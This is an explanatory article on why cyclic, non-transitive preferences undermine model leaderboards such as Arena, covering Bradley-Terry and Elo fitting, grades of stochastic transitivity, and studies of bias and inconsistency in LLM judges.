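# Non-transitive pairwise comparisons and the reliability of model preference leaderboards

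## Pairwise comparisons, leaderboards and cyclic preferences

A preference leaderboard ranks language models by how often their answers beat those of other models. It is built from pairwise comparisons, in which a judge (a person or another language model) sees two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. This method suits requests that have no answer key, such as a letter of complaint or advice on a quarrel with a neighbour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write down rules for one.

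Ranking models from best to worst assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if model A beats model B, and B beats C, then A beats C. Here "beats" means winning more than half of the comparisons between the two. But votes can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Any ranking of these three models contradicts at least one of the results.

### From a prompt to a ranking

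On Arena, the best-known site of this kind, a visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for the better answer, and the site then reveals which models wrote them, as Arena's *How It Works* explains. Some judges see no difference, and in the human votes that Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* catalogues, a tie counts as 0.5, a win as 1 and a loss as 0.

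The operator groups the votes by pair of models and computes win rates for each pair. The win rate of model A against model B, written p(A, B), is the share of their comparisons that A wins. The table of all these rates is the win-rate matrix. When each tie counts as half a win for each model, p(B, A) = 1 − p(A, B), so each pair contributes one independent number, and n models give n(n − 1)/2 of them.

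Take three models. A beats B in 70% of comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 55%. Their win-rate matrix looks like this:

| | against A | against B | against C | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 45% | 57.5% |
| B | 30% | – | 60% | 45% |
| C | 55% | 40% | – | 47.5% |

The last step reduces the table to one number per model and sorts the models by it. The simplest way is to average each row. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model one score and predicts win rates from the differences between scores. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues) describes the fit as a logistic regression that predicts who wins. Operators often print the scores on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

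In the example, the averages rank A first, C second and B third. This ranking contradicts two of the three head-to-head results, since C beats A and B beats C, and a reader who saw only the ranking couldn't know this. No order agrees with all three results, but the order A, B, C contradicts only the narrowest one, C's 55% against A.

The matrix also doesn't show which prompts and voters produced each number. On Arena, visitors bring their own prompts, and the Stanford lab notes that a prompt almost never recurs across different pairs of models. The 70% for A against B and the 60% for B against C would therefore come from different questions and mostly from different people. The two figures are comparable only if Arena assigns prompts to pairs of models at random. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy close to that. Public models usually have equal chances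 of selection, but new and leading ones get extra weight, and the regression reweights the votes to correct for this.

### Arena, and leaderboards with a model as judge

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was called LMArena when Reuters reported on its funding in January 2026, and was renamed Arena later that year. Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on 22 November 2026 in its Text Arena, the board for everyday chat. Other boards rank models for web development, search, images and video. Arena (2026) reported more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users across all boards when it announced annualized revenue of $100 million.

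That revenue comes from a paid evaluation service. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major AI laboratory uses the leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticises it at length but still calls it the "go-to leaderboard" for the most capable systems. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in an October 2026 funding round (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Alongside the round, the company released an Alignment Index, which is meant to measure how far AI departs from human values in real use.

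The differences at the top of the Text Arena are small. In November 2026 the leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had a rating of 1,527, which was 7 points above the second model and 34 above the fifteenth. On the Elo scale, a 7-point gap predicts a win rate of 51%, and a 34-point gap predicts 55%. C's advantage over A in the running example is therefore as large as the first model's predicted advantage over the fifteenth.

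Arena lists a margin of error and a range of possible ranks beside each rating. One version of the table gave the leader 1,526 ± 10 on 4,273 votes, with a rank between first and third, while the tenth entry's rank was between fourth and twenty-first. These ranges show how uncertain each score is, but not whether a single score per model adequately describes the votes. The data for checking that are limited. The 427 models form 90,951 pairs, so 9.2 million votes spread evenly would give about 100 per pair. At 100 votes, the standard error of a win rate is about 5 percentage points, which makes a 55% win rate hard to distinguish from an even split. Arena also retires older models from its battles, so if one model was withdrawn before another arrived, the two were never compared directly.

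Other leaderboards replace the crowd with a language model. The operator fixes a list of prompts, collects every model's answers and has a judge model choose between pairs of them according to written instructions. The procedure is fast and cheap, and anyone with the same prompts and judge can repeat it. It measures the judge model's preferences on a chosen set of tasks, whereas Arena measures its visitors' preferences on whatever they type. Many of these benchmarks compare every model with one fixed baseline model, which fills only one column of the win-rate matrix and so cannot reveal a cycle.

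### Grades of transitivity

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case in which transitivity fails. Rock always beats scissors, scissors always beat paper, and paper always beats rock. No three scores can reproduce these results, because rock would have to score higher than scissors, scissors higher than paper, and paper higher than rock. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) use the game to illustrate this limitation of every method that predicts a result from the difference between two scores.

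Win rates are seldom 0% or 100%, so statisticians use graded versions of the rule, called stochastic transitivity. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) lists them in order of strictness. The first three apply when model i wins at least half of its comparisons against model j, and j wins at least half against model k. Each sets a minimum win rate for i against k. The last column below shows how often A would have to beat C under each rule in the running example, where A beats B in 70% of comparisons and B beats C in 60%.

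| Grade | Condition | A against C |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | p(i, k) ≥ ½ | at least 50% |
| Moderate | p(i, k) ≥ the smaller of p(i, j) and p(j, k) | at least 60% |
| Strong | p(i, k) ≥ the larger of p(i, j) and p(j, k) | at least 70% |
| Linear | p(i, j) = F(s(i) − s(j)) for every pair | 78% under Bradley-Terry |

In the linear condition, s(i) is the score of model i, and F is a fixed, increasing function that converts a difference in scores into a win rate, with F(0) = ½. The Bradley-Terry model is one instance, in which odds multiply along a chain. In the example, A's odds against B are 7 to 3 and B's odds against C are 3 to 2, so A's odds against C should be 7 to 2, a win rate of 78%. Thurstone's older model, which takes F from the normal distribution, also gives 78%. The observed win rate is 45%, which fails even the weak condition.

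Each grade implies the ones above it in the table, but none implies the one below it. The least obvious case is that strong transitivity does not imply linear transitivity. Suppose A won 70% of comparisons against both B and C, and B won 60% against C. Strong transitivity would hold, but linear transitivity would fail. A strictly increasing F gives equal win rates only for equal score differences, so B and C would need the same score, and B could not then win 60% against C.

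Weak stochastic transitivity is the grade that determines whether a ranking exists. Okahara and colleagues note that it holds exactly when a single order of all the models, possibly with ties, agrees with every pairwise majority. An exact tie can also break it. If A and B draw at 50% while B beats C and C beats A, no order fits, even though there is no strict cycle because neither A nor B has a majority over the other. This case is relevant to leading models because their win rates against each other are close to 50%.

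### How consistent judges produce a cycle

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in his 1785 essay on majority decisions that voters who each hold a consistent ranking can together produce a cyclic majority. A cycle is therefore not necessarily a sign of careless judging.

Suppose that the comparisons fall into three groups of equal size, and that each group ranks the models in its own way:

| Group | Ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A |
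|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | C, A, B | yes | no | yes |

Every column has two yeses, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons, even though each group's ranking is consistent. The groups may be readers who want brevity, readers who want warmth and readers who want detail, or they may be groups of prompts. If A is the best of the three at programming, B at fiction and C at factual questions, with the other places falling as in the table, then judges who agree on every prompt still produce the cycle.

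A mix of consistent rankings can exactly reproduce the unequal win rates in the running example. In one such mix, 30% of comparisons follow the ranking A > B > C, 30% follow B > C > A, 25% follow C > A > B, and 15% follow A > C > B. A then ranks above B in 30 + 25 + 15 = 70% of comparisons, B above C in 30 + 30 = 60%, and C above A in 30 + 25 = 55%.

Disagreement of this kind can explain only some cycles. Any consistent ranking satisfies at least one and at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". The three win rates from any mixture of rankings must therefore add up to between 100% and 200%. The win rates in the running example add up to 185%, which is within this range. If each model had beaten the next in 80% of comparisons, the sum would be 240%, and no mixture of consistent rankings could account for it. Either individual judgements would be cyclic, or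 the three pairs would have been compared using different kinds of prompts or judges.

Individual judgements can also be cyclic, for much the same reason. A judge might check accuracy, tone and brevity and prefer whichever answer is better on at least two of the three. If the answers rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on tone and C, A, B on brevity, this judge always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The three preference rates then sum to 300%, as in rock-paper-scissors. Okahara and colleagues cite documented cycles in animal dominance, competitive games and human choice. They find a common explanation in the literature, which is that the comparisons are heterogeneous, either because they mix several transitive orders or because more than one attribute decides who wins.

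A cycle is harder to detect when the judgments within each group are noisier. Fang and colleagues describe mixtures of Bradley-Terry models, in which each group has its own scores and its own level of randomness. If each of the three equal groups prefers its first model to its second in 70% of comparisons, and its second to its third in 70%, then under Bradley-Terry it prefers its first to its third in 84%. A then beats B 70% of the time in groups 1 and 3 but only 16% in group 2, so its overall win rate is 52%. The cycle remains, but with win rates of 52% instead of 67%, it would take thousands of votes per pair to distinguish from a draw, so a table without visible cycles is weak evidence that the groups agree.

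A 70% win rate for A over B may mean that A's answers are better and judges miss this three times in ten, or that 70% of judges firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B. The win rate alone does not show which. Halpern and colleagues point out that standard methods of learning from human feedback treat conflicting judgements as noisy observations of one shared truth. They argue that where people actually disagree, fitting one score amounts to combining their preferences by a voting rule.

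Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith gave the standard way of counting cycles in a 1940 paper on the method of paired comparisons. They called a cycle of three items a circular triad and measured a judge's inconsistency by the number of these triads. If no pair is tied, this number can be calculated from how many others each model beats. A triple without a cycle has exactly one model that beats both others, while a circular triad has none. If model i beats a(i) others, it beats both other models in a(i)(a(i) − 1)/2 triples. Adding these up over all models gives the number of triples without a cycle, and subtracting that sum from the total number of triples gives the number of circular triads. In the running example, each model beats one other, so the sum is zero and the single triple is circular.

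The 427 models on the Text Arena form about 12.9 million triads, most of which have too few votes for a count of cyclic triads to mean much. The count also ignores margins, so a cycle in which each model beats the next 51% of the time counts as much as one in which each wins 90% of the time. Okahara and colleagues therefore warn that the number of cyclic triads does not necessarily rise with the distance from a transitive table.

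### When the order holds but the sizes do not fit

A table can have no cycles and still not fit one score per model. If A beat C in 55% of comparisons in the running example, instead of losing 55% of them, the order A, B, C would agree with every majority and weak transitivity would hold. Moderate transitivity would fail, because 55% is below 60%.

Here the results agree on the order of the models but not on the distances between them. On the Elo scale, A's 70% result against B corresponds to a lead of 147 points, and B's 60% result against C to a lead of 70 points. Together, these put A 218 points ahead of C after rounding, which predicts the 78% in the table of grades. The head-to-head result of 55% corresponds to a lead of only 35 points. A is better than C on either calculation, but the size of its lead depends on whether one uses the comparisons through B or the direct comparison.

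We should expect some misfit of this sort in any real table. Fang and colleagues explain that n models have n(n − 1)/2 free win rates, but the Bradley-Terry model has only n − 1 free scores to match them. For 427 models, that is 426 scores for 90,951 win rates. An exact fit is very unlikely, so the practical question is how large the misfit is and whether it affects the claim being made.

Even when preferences contain no cycle, a leaderboard may not rank the Condorcet winner first. Suppose A beats B in 51% of comparisons and C in 51%, while B beats C in 90%. Moderate transitivity holds, and A is the Condorcet winner because it beats every other model head to head. But A's average win rate is 51% and B's is 69.5%, because B beats C so often. A leaderboard that sorts by average win rate therefore puts B first. So does one that fits Bradley-Terry scores to equal numbers of comparisons per pair,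 since Halpern and colleagues show that the two methods then give the same order.

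## Collecting comparisons with a language model as judge

A language model used as a judge can compare any two answers to any prompt, in either order, as often as the budget allows, whereas Arena relies on prompts from its visitors. The operator therefore chooses which cells of the win-rate matrix to fill, as well as the judge, the order of the answers, the number of prompts and whether the judge may declare a tie. These choices affect the ranking, and some can create cycles that a more careful procedure would avoid.

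### What a fixed baseline hides

Comparing every model with one fixed baseline requires the fewest judgments. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, uses GPT-4-Turbo as the baseline, and Arena-Hard, which has 750 prompts in its second version, also uses a fixed baseline. With 20 models, one of which is the baseline, this design needs 19 comparisons per prompt, while a round robin, which compares every pair of models, needs 190.

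In the running example, the choice of baseline determines the whole ranking. Each row below uses one of the three models as the baseline and ranks all three by their win rates against it, counting the baseline's own win rate as 50%.

| Baseline | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 55% | C, A, B |
| B | 70% | 50% | 40% | A, B, C |
| C | 45% | 60% | 50% | B, C, A |

Every model comes first under one baseline and last under another.

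The order can depend on the baseline even without a cycle. If A beat C in 55% of comparisons instead of losing 55%, using A, B and C as the baseline would give the orders A, C, B; A, B, C; and B, A, C, respectively. Ties aside, all baselines give the same order only if the table satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, which means that a model that beats another also does at least as well as it against every third model.

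### Non-transitive verdicts on AlpacaEval

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in practice with 20 models from the AlpacaEval leaderboard, using GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. They recorded the probability the judge gave to each answer, such as 0.8 or 0.55, rather than just which answer it preferred. For each pair of answers, they queried the judge twice in each order and averaged the four results.

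They first examined four triples of models, some close in strength and some far apart, and counted the instructions on which the judge's three preferences were not transitive. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, this happened on 4% of instructions for the triple with the widest gaps in strength and 8% for the triple with the narrowest. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it happened on 21% to 23% for every triple.

Most of these cases involve ties rather than cycles. Xu and colleagues treated any preference between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, and they counted it as a violation if A tied with B and B with C but A beat C. A judge with a consistent scale can produce this pattern. Under Bradley-Terry, preferences of 0.52 for A over B and 0.52 for B over C imply 0.54 for A over C, which is outside the tie band. Without the band, the shares dropped to between 0.25% and 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and between 0.25% and 2.0%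 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's higher original figure came almost entirely from near-ties.

Counting violations also gives a narrow miss the same weight as a complete reversal. Xu and colleagues therefore added a graded measure, soft non-transitivity deviation. For each pair in a triple, they predicted the win rate from the log-odds of the other two pairs, as in the Bradley-Terry model. They compared the predicted and observed rates using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match, and averaged the result over the three pairs. In the running example, the predicted rates for A over B, B over C and A over C are 35%, 26% and 78%, while the observed rates are 70%, 60% and 45%. The deviation is about 0.06, using natural logarithms. The average deviation in the table of win rates between the 20 models was 0.0004, so the running example is far more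 cyclic than the typical triple in that table.

After averaging over all instructions, Xu and colleagues found no full cycle between models with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. However, when they used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank under every baseline, and an average of 61% kept their rank between any two baselines. The deviations from transitivity were small, but a few points are enough to reorder models of similar strength. For example, GPT-4-Turbo drew with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Perfect transitivity would predict the same 68% for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, and the observed rate was 72%. Some models would have changed places by chance even with a perfectly transitive judge, because a win rate near 50% on 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 1.8 points.

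### Answer order, reasoning and ties

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. It can produce a cycle regardless of the answers' content. If a judge always picks the first answer, and the operator shows A before B, B before C and C before A, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Xu and colleagues checked whether all three of the judge's preferences on each instruction stayed the same when the order of the responses changed. For the closest triple, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, they did on 217 of the 805 instructions. Only one of those 217 was non-transitive, compared with 67 of the other 588. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, at least one preference changed on more than 96% of instructions. Xu and colleagues conclude that non-transitivity has two causes, position bias and the judge's own shifting criteria, but for this triple and prompt,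 the only evidence for the second cause is the one consistent instruction that was non-transitive.

Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts reduced non-transitive cases by 17% to 44% with GPT-4-Turbo, compared with judging each pair once in a random order. The reduction was smallest for the closest models. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased the number of cases, because opposite verdicts in the two orders average to a near-tie. Using a single random order can also create cycles between whole models. When Xu and colleagues kept the same answers and judge but only one randomly ordered call per comparison, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, Yi-34B-Chat beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

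The wording of the judge's instructions matters too. For the closest triple, GPT-4-Turbo gave these results on the 805 instructions:

| Judge's task | Unaffected by order | Non-transitive, with tie band | Non-transitive, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Verdict with a checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Reasoning, then verdict | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |

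Written reasoning made the judge less sensitive to order but more than doubled the number of non-transitive instructions. Adding the checklist to written reasoning raised the number further, from 153 to 177 with the tie band. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out the judge's own criteria, which may conflict with the checklist. Allowing the judge to declare ties made it more sensitive to order again. The number of violations fell slightly when counted with the tie band but almost doubled when counted without it. A figure for "non-transitive judgements" is therefore hard to interpret unless the operator explains how they treated ties.

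### Round robins and cheaper tournaments

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose a full round robin, with Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the results. They compared its ranking with Arena's using the Kendall correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation with Arena was 86.3% for the round robin and 82.1% for AlpacaEval, with both methods correcting for the judge's preference for long answers.

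Twenty models form 190 pairs, so AlpacaEval disagreed with Arena on 17 of them and the round robin disagreed on 13. That is a small improvement for ten times as many comparisons, given that the length correction alone had reduced AlpacaEval's disagreements from 35 to 17. Arena also changes over time, and *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports that AlpacaEval and similar benchmarks now correlate less with it than they did at release. The stronger reason to run a round robin is that it fills the whole win-rate matrix, so anyone can check it for cycles.

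Xu and colleagues also tested a design that needs fewer comparisons, based on Swiss-system chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar results. A new model first plays a randomly chosen model from the leaderboard. After each match, the operator refits the scores and pairs the new model with the closest-rated model it has not yet played. On a leaderboard of 20 models, a new model needs about five opponents instead of 20. The rankings agreed with Arena almost as well as those from the full round robin. However, this design leaves many cells of the matrix empty, and a cycle among three models can be detected only if all three have played each other.

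### Picking a baseline and the number of prompts

Some operators will still need a baseline to limit costs. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 models as baselines on Arena-Hard, with five newer open-weight judges. The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the ranking based on OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, differed from the full round robin on 21 of 231 pairs. The ranking based on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, differed on five.

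This is because o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt helps to separate two models only if they get different verdicts against the baseline. With o3 as baseline, the verdicts differed in 45% of cases on average, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the most informative baseline.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts an operator needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two models, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The first column below gives the win rate among the prompts that separate the two models. The second column applies to a direct comparison without ties.

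| Win rate | Direct comparison | Best baseline (61%) | o3 as baseline (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

In the running example, 37 prompts would probably be enough to show that A beats B, but showing that C beats A with a 55% win rate takes 617. The narrowest result in a suspected cycle therefore determines how many prompts are needed. Detecting a difference of that size by comparing both models with a baseline takes more prompts than either AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard contains.

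For two or three models, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing every pair, which takes no more comparisons than using an outside baseline. For larger sets, they suggest running only the comparisons that the claim depends on. If the operator needs a full ranking but cannot compare every pair, they advise using a mid-ranked model as the baseline and checking it in advance on a small sample. Ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative baselines. Their advice assumes that cycles on individual prompts largely cancel out over a whole benchmark. The AlpacaEval results support this for GPT-4-Turbo when it judges each pair of responses in both orders, but the results could differ with another judge or set of prompts.

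Repeating an evaluation with a second baseline is an easy way to test whether the ranking depends on the choice of baseline. *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, did this with Claude Opus 4.1 as the alternative baseline. The win rates shifted, but the ranking stayed largely the same.

### Newer judges

GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo are now several generations old, and later studies report mixed results for their successors. On long-form answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% of testable triples with GPT-4o as judge, 12.2% with Llama 4 and 15.3% with Gemini 2.5. These rates are higher than those on AlpacaEval partly because *LFQA-HP-1M* excludes as untestable any triple in which one answer won both of its comparisons, which rules out a cycle.

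In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 13 judges six answers to each of 650 questions and had them compare all 15 pairs in both orders. When the answers came from six models of very different strength, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, contradicted itself between the two orders on 7% of pairs. When all six came from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself on 25% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 44%. These figures include random variation between calls as well as position bias.

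Feng and colleagues also counted how many of the 30 verdicts on a question would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average was 4.1 on the harder set. Each contradiction between the two orders requires at least one change, which accounts for about 3.75 of the 4.1. Only a small part of the total therefore comes from cycles that remain after the contradictions are resolved.

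Having the judge write its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair reduced contradictions by 16%. This targets cycles that arise when a judge weighs accuracy in one comparison and tone in the next. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also became more consistent as its reasoning effort increased, but written reasoning increased non-transitivity in GPT-4-Turbo, so operators should test the effect on their own judge.

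Position bias has faded in some models but not all. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found strong bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and almost none in reasoning models such as DeepSeek-V3.2. Yet *Tampered ML* (2026), which tested whether models could spot planted flaws in machine-learning research, found a marked bias in Claude Opus 4.6. In *BayesJudge* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no bias when comparing summaries, while Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured whichever summary came second. Judging each pair in both orders remains a sensible default, and it also lets the operator measure the bias on the task at hand.

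Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested five recent judges on 4,000 human-voted Arena comparisons between nine models. They showed each judge every pair of responses in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts conflicted. Depending on the judge, the two verdicts agreed in 78.5% to 89.4% of comparisons.

The choice of judge changed the ranking much more than these figures suggest. Of the 36 possible pairs of the nine models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ranked two differently from the human ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each ranked six differently, and GPT-6 Luna ranked 15 differently. A majority vote of all five judges did no better than the best single judge. Han and Kim note that closer agreement with Arena's voters does not make a judge's verdicts more correct. But an operator who wants to predict human votes can't assume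 that a larger model is a better judge, and the most direct way to choose one is to check the candidates against a sample of human votes.

Judges can also favour models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four older open-weight model families and found that this bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A judge from outside the families on the leaderboard avoids this problem.

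### Deleting cyclic judgements

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes inconsistent judgements before using the data. For each question, it draws a graph with an arrow from the losing answer to the winning one, and a two-way arrow where the verdict changed with the order of the answers. It then finds groups in which every answer can be reached from every other by following the arrows. Within each group, it ranks the answers by number of wins and discards the judgements that contradict this ranking. About 80% of the data remained.

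Yu and colleagues used the cleaned data to train a judge, not to build a leaderboard. The share of answers caught in inconsistent groups fell from 64% to 50.5%, but agreement with human evaluators rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The judge had become much more consistent and hardly more accurate. (These shares look alarming beside the AlpacaEval figures, but they count answers rather than instructions, and a single two-way arrow can pull a long chain of answers into a group.)

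In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) filter the comparisons used to build a leaderboard. They had GPT-5.2 write four paraphrases of each of the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a benchmark with eight categories. A judge compared all pairs of 20 models on every version of each question, producing one graph per version and 50 per category. They counted the cycles of three and four models in each graph, kept the 25 least cyclic graphs in each category, and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to samples of those graphs.

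Huang and colleagues measured accuracy as distance from Arena's ranking, where 0 means the same order and 1 means the reverse. Filtering reduced the average distance from 0.068 to 0.056 with GPT-5 as judge, and from 0.083 to 0.070 with M-Prometheus-14B, an open judge model. With each judge, filtering reduced the distance in five of the eight categories. In the humanities, it increased the distance from 0.044 to 0.061 with GPT-5.

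The deleted judgements may not have been noise. Huang and colleagues prove that, in a simple model, keeping only graphs without cycles halves the number of graphs needed to recover the true ranking. The proof assumes that a true ranking exists and that each verdict departs from it independently, by chance. Every cycle is noise under those assumptions, so an operator cannot use the theorem to determine whether a particular cycle is noise. Huang and colleagues also warn that where preferences really are cyclic, the filtered ranking is only the closest transitive approximation.

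This kind of filter also misses one form of disagreement and can distort another. Suppose the cycle in the running example comes from a mix of prompts, each with its own consistent ranking of A, B and C. No single prompt contains a cycle, so the filter deletes nothing and the cycle between the models remains. If a judge instead produces cycles because accuracy, tone and brevity favor different responses, the filter removes the prompts on which those qualities conflict.

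Deletion can also exaggerate differences between models, because cycles are more common when answers are close in quality. Suppose model A beats model B on 70 of 100 prompts where the answers clearly differ in quality, and on 50 of 100 where they are close. A's overall win rate is 60%. If the filter removes only the close prompts, the win rate rises to 70% and A's Elo lead rises from 70 to 147 points.

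Repeating the judgements can help separate noise from stable disagreement. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank? A Tale of Triads and Triage*, studied models that rank people for homelessness services and emergency care. They measured consistency within a run by the coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the ratio of the number of three-way cycles to the largest number possible. It is 1 for a table without cycles and 0 for the running example. They measured stability between runs by the Kendall correlation of the resulting rankings.

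Both measures are needed because a judge can be consistent within a run but unstable between runs, or the reverse. For example, a judge that produces a new random order on every run has no cycles, but its rankings are useless, while one that repeats the same cycle on every run is perfectly stable but inconsistent. In the tests by Pokharel and colleagues, a Llama model was always the most consistent within a run, while a Qwen model was the most stable between runs.

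If a cycle disappears when the operator repeats the comparisons, it was probably noise, and averaging more runs will remove it without the need to delete any judgements. If it keeps returning, it may reflect a fixed bias in the judge or a real conflict between the qualities that people want, and human votes on the same answers are the best way to find out which. An operator who still filters should publish the ranking with and without the deleted judgements, along with the share removed for each pair of models.

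## Fitting Bradley-Terry ratings and seeing how cycles distort them

A Bradley-Terry fit returns a rating for every model whether or not the votes contain a cycle. If they do, the order of the ratings depends on how many votes each pair received, so two operators who observe the same win rates can publish different winners.

### From votes to ratings

The Bradley-Terry model gives each language model i a positive strength, γ(i), and predicts that i beats j with probability

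p(i, j) = γ(i) / (γ(i) + γ(j)).

A model of strength 3 should therefore beat a model of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. Most software works with the natural logarithm of the strength, the score s(i) = ln γ(i), which turns the formula into

p(i, j) = σ(s(i) − s(j)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The difference between two scores is then the predicted log-odds. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any prediction, as Fang and colleagues note, so the operator has to fix the zero point, for example by making the scores sum to zero.

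Let w(i, j) be the number of comparisons that model i won against model j. The fitted scores maximise the log-likelihood, which is the sum of w(i, j) × ln σ(s(i) − s(j)) over all ordered pairs. Some chain of comparisons must link every model to every other, or the scores of separate groups have no common scale. A model that wins every vote has no finite fitted score, because raising its score always improves the likelihood. Arena describes an optional penalty on large scores, which keeps such a score finite and ensures a unique solution when votes are few.

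On the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds, the rating is 1,000 + (400 / ln 10) × s(i), or about 1,000 + 174 × s(i), with the 1,000 chosen arbitrarily. Arena says it multiplies scores by 400 and adds 1,000, which matches the Elo scale only if the scores are base-10 logarithms. Multiplying natural-log scores by 400 would make every gap 2.3 times as large as it should be.

At the maximum, a small change in any one score leaves the log-likelihood unchanged. With n(i, j) for the number of comparisons between i and j, this gives one equation per model:

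Σⱼ w(i, j) = Σⱼ n(i, j) × σ(s(i) − s(j)).

The left side is the number of comparisons that model i won, and the right side is the number that the scores predict. The fit therefore matches each model's total wins, but it may not match the results for any single pair. For a fixed number of votes per pair, the totals alone determine the ratings. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that many different win-rate matrices produce identical ratings.

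### Batch fits and sequential updates

The original Elo procedure updates the ratings after every game. If i beats j, i gains K × (1 − p(i, j)) points and j loses the same number, where p(i, j) is the probability that i wins, calculated from the ratings before the game. Balduzzi and colleagues give 16 and 32 as the usual values of K. With K = 32, a model that beats an equally rated opponent gains 16 points, and one that beats an opponent rated 200 points higher gains 24.

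Ratings that are updated after each vote depend on the order of the votes. Suppose three models start at 1,000, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each has one win and one loss, so a batch fit, which uses all the votes at once, rates them equally. Sequential updates leave C at 1,000.8, B at 1,000.7 and A at 998.5.

Chatbot Arena used sequential updates at first. In December 2023, when the site had collected over 130,000 votes on more than 40 models, Chiang and colleagues replaced them with a batch Bradley-Terry fit and reported much more stable ratings. A sequential rating never converges, which Arena describes as both a benefit and a drawback. This lets it follow a player whose skill changes, as a chess player's does, but a released version of a language model usually stays the same, so old votes remain informative.

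Switching to a batch fit does not solve the problem of cycles. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that for a fixed schedule exactly one set of ratings makes the expected sequential change zero, even when preferences are cyclic. A batch fit finds the same set. Sequential ratings tend to move towards it, although Hamilton and colleagues could not prove that the ratings settle into a stable distribution around it.

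### What Arena-Rank fits

Arena publishes its fitting code as a Python package. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* announcement describes a batch Bradley-Terry fit and an extension that accounts for features of the individual comparison, such as the difference in length between the two answers. In the extension, the predicted log-odds are s(i) − s(j) plus each feature times its own coefficient. Arena uses it for its style-controlled leaderboards, which try to separate the effect of an answer's presentation from that of its content.

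Arena has since added terms to its fits to correct for biases in its votes. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary chat sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the conversation. When Arena started counting these votes in May 2026, it added a term for each bias to the text, vision, search and document fits.

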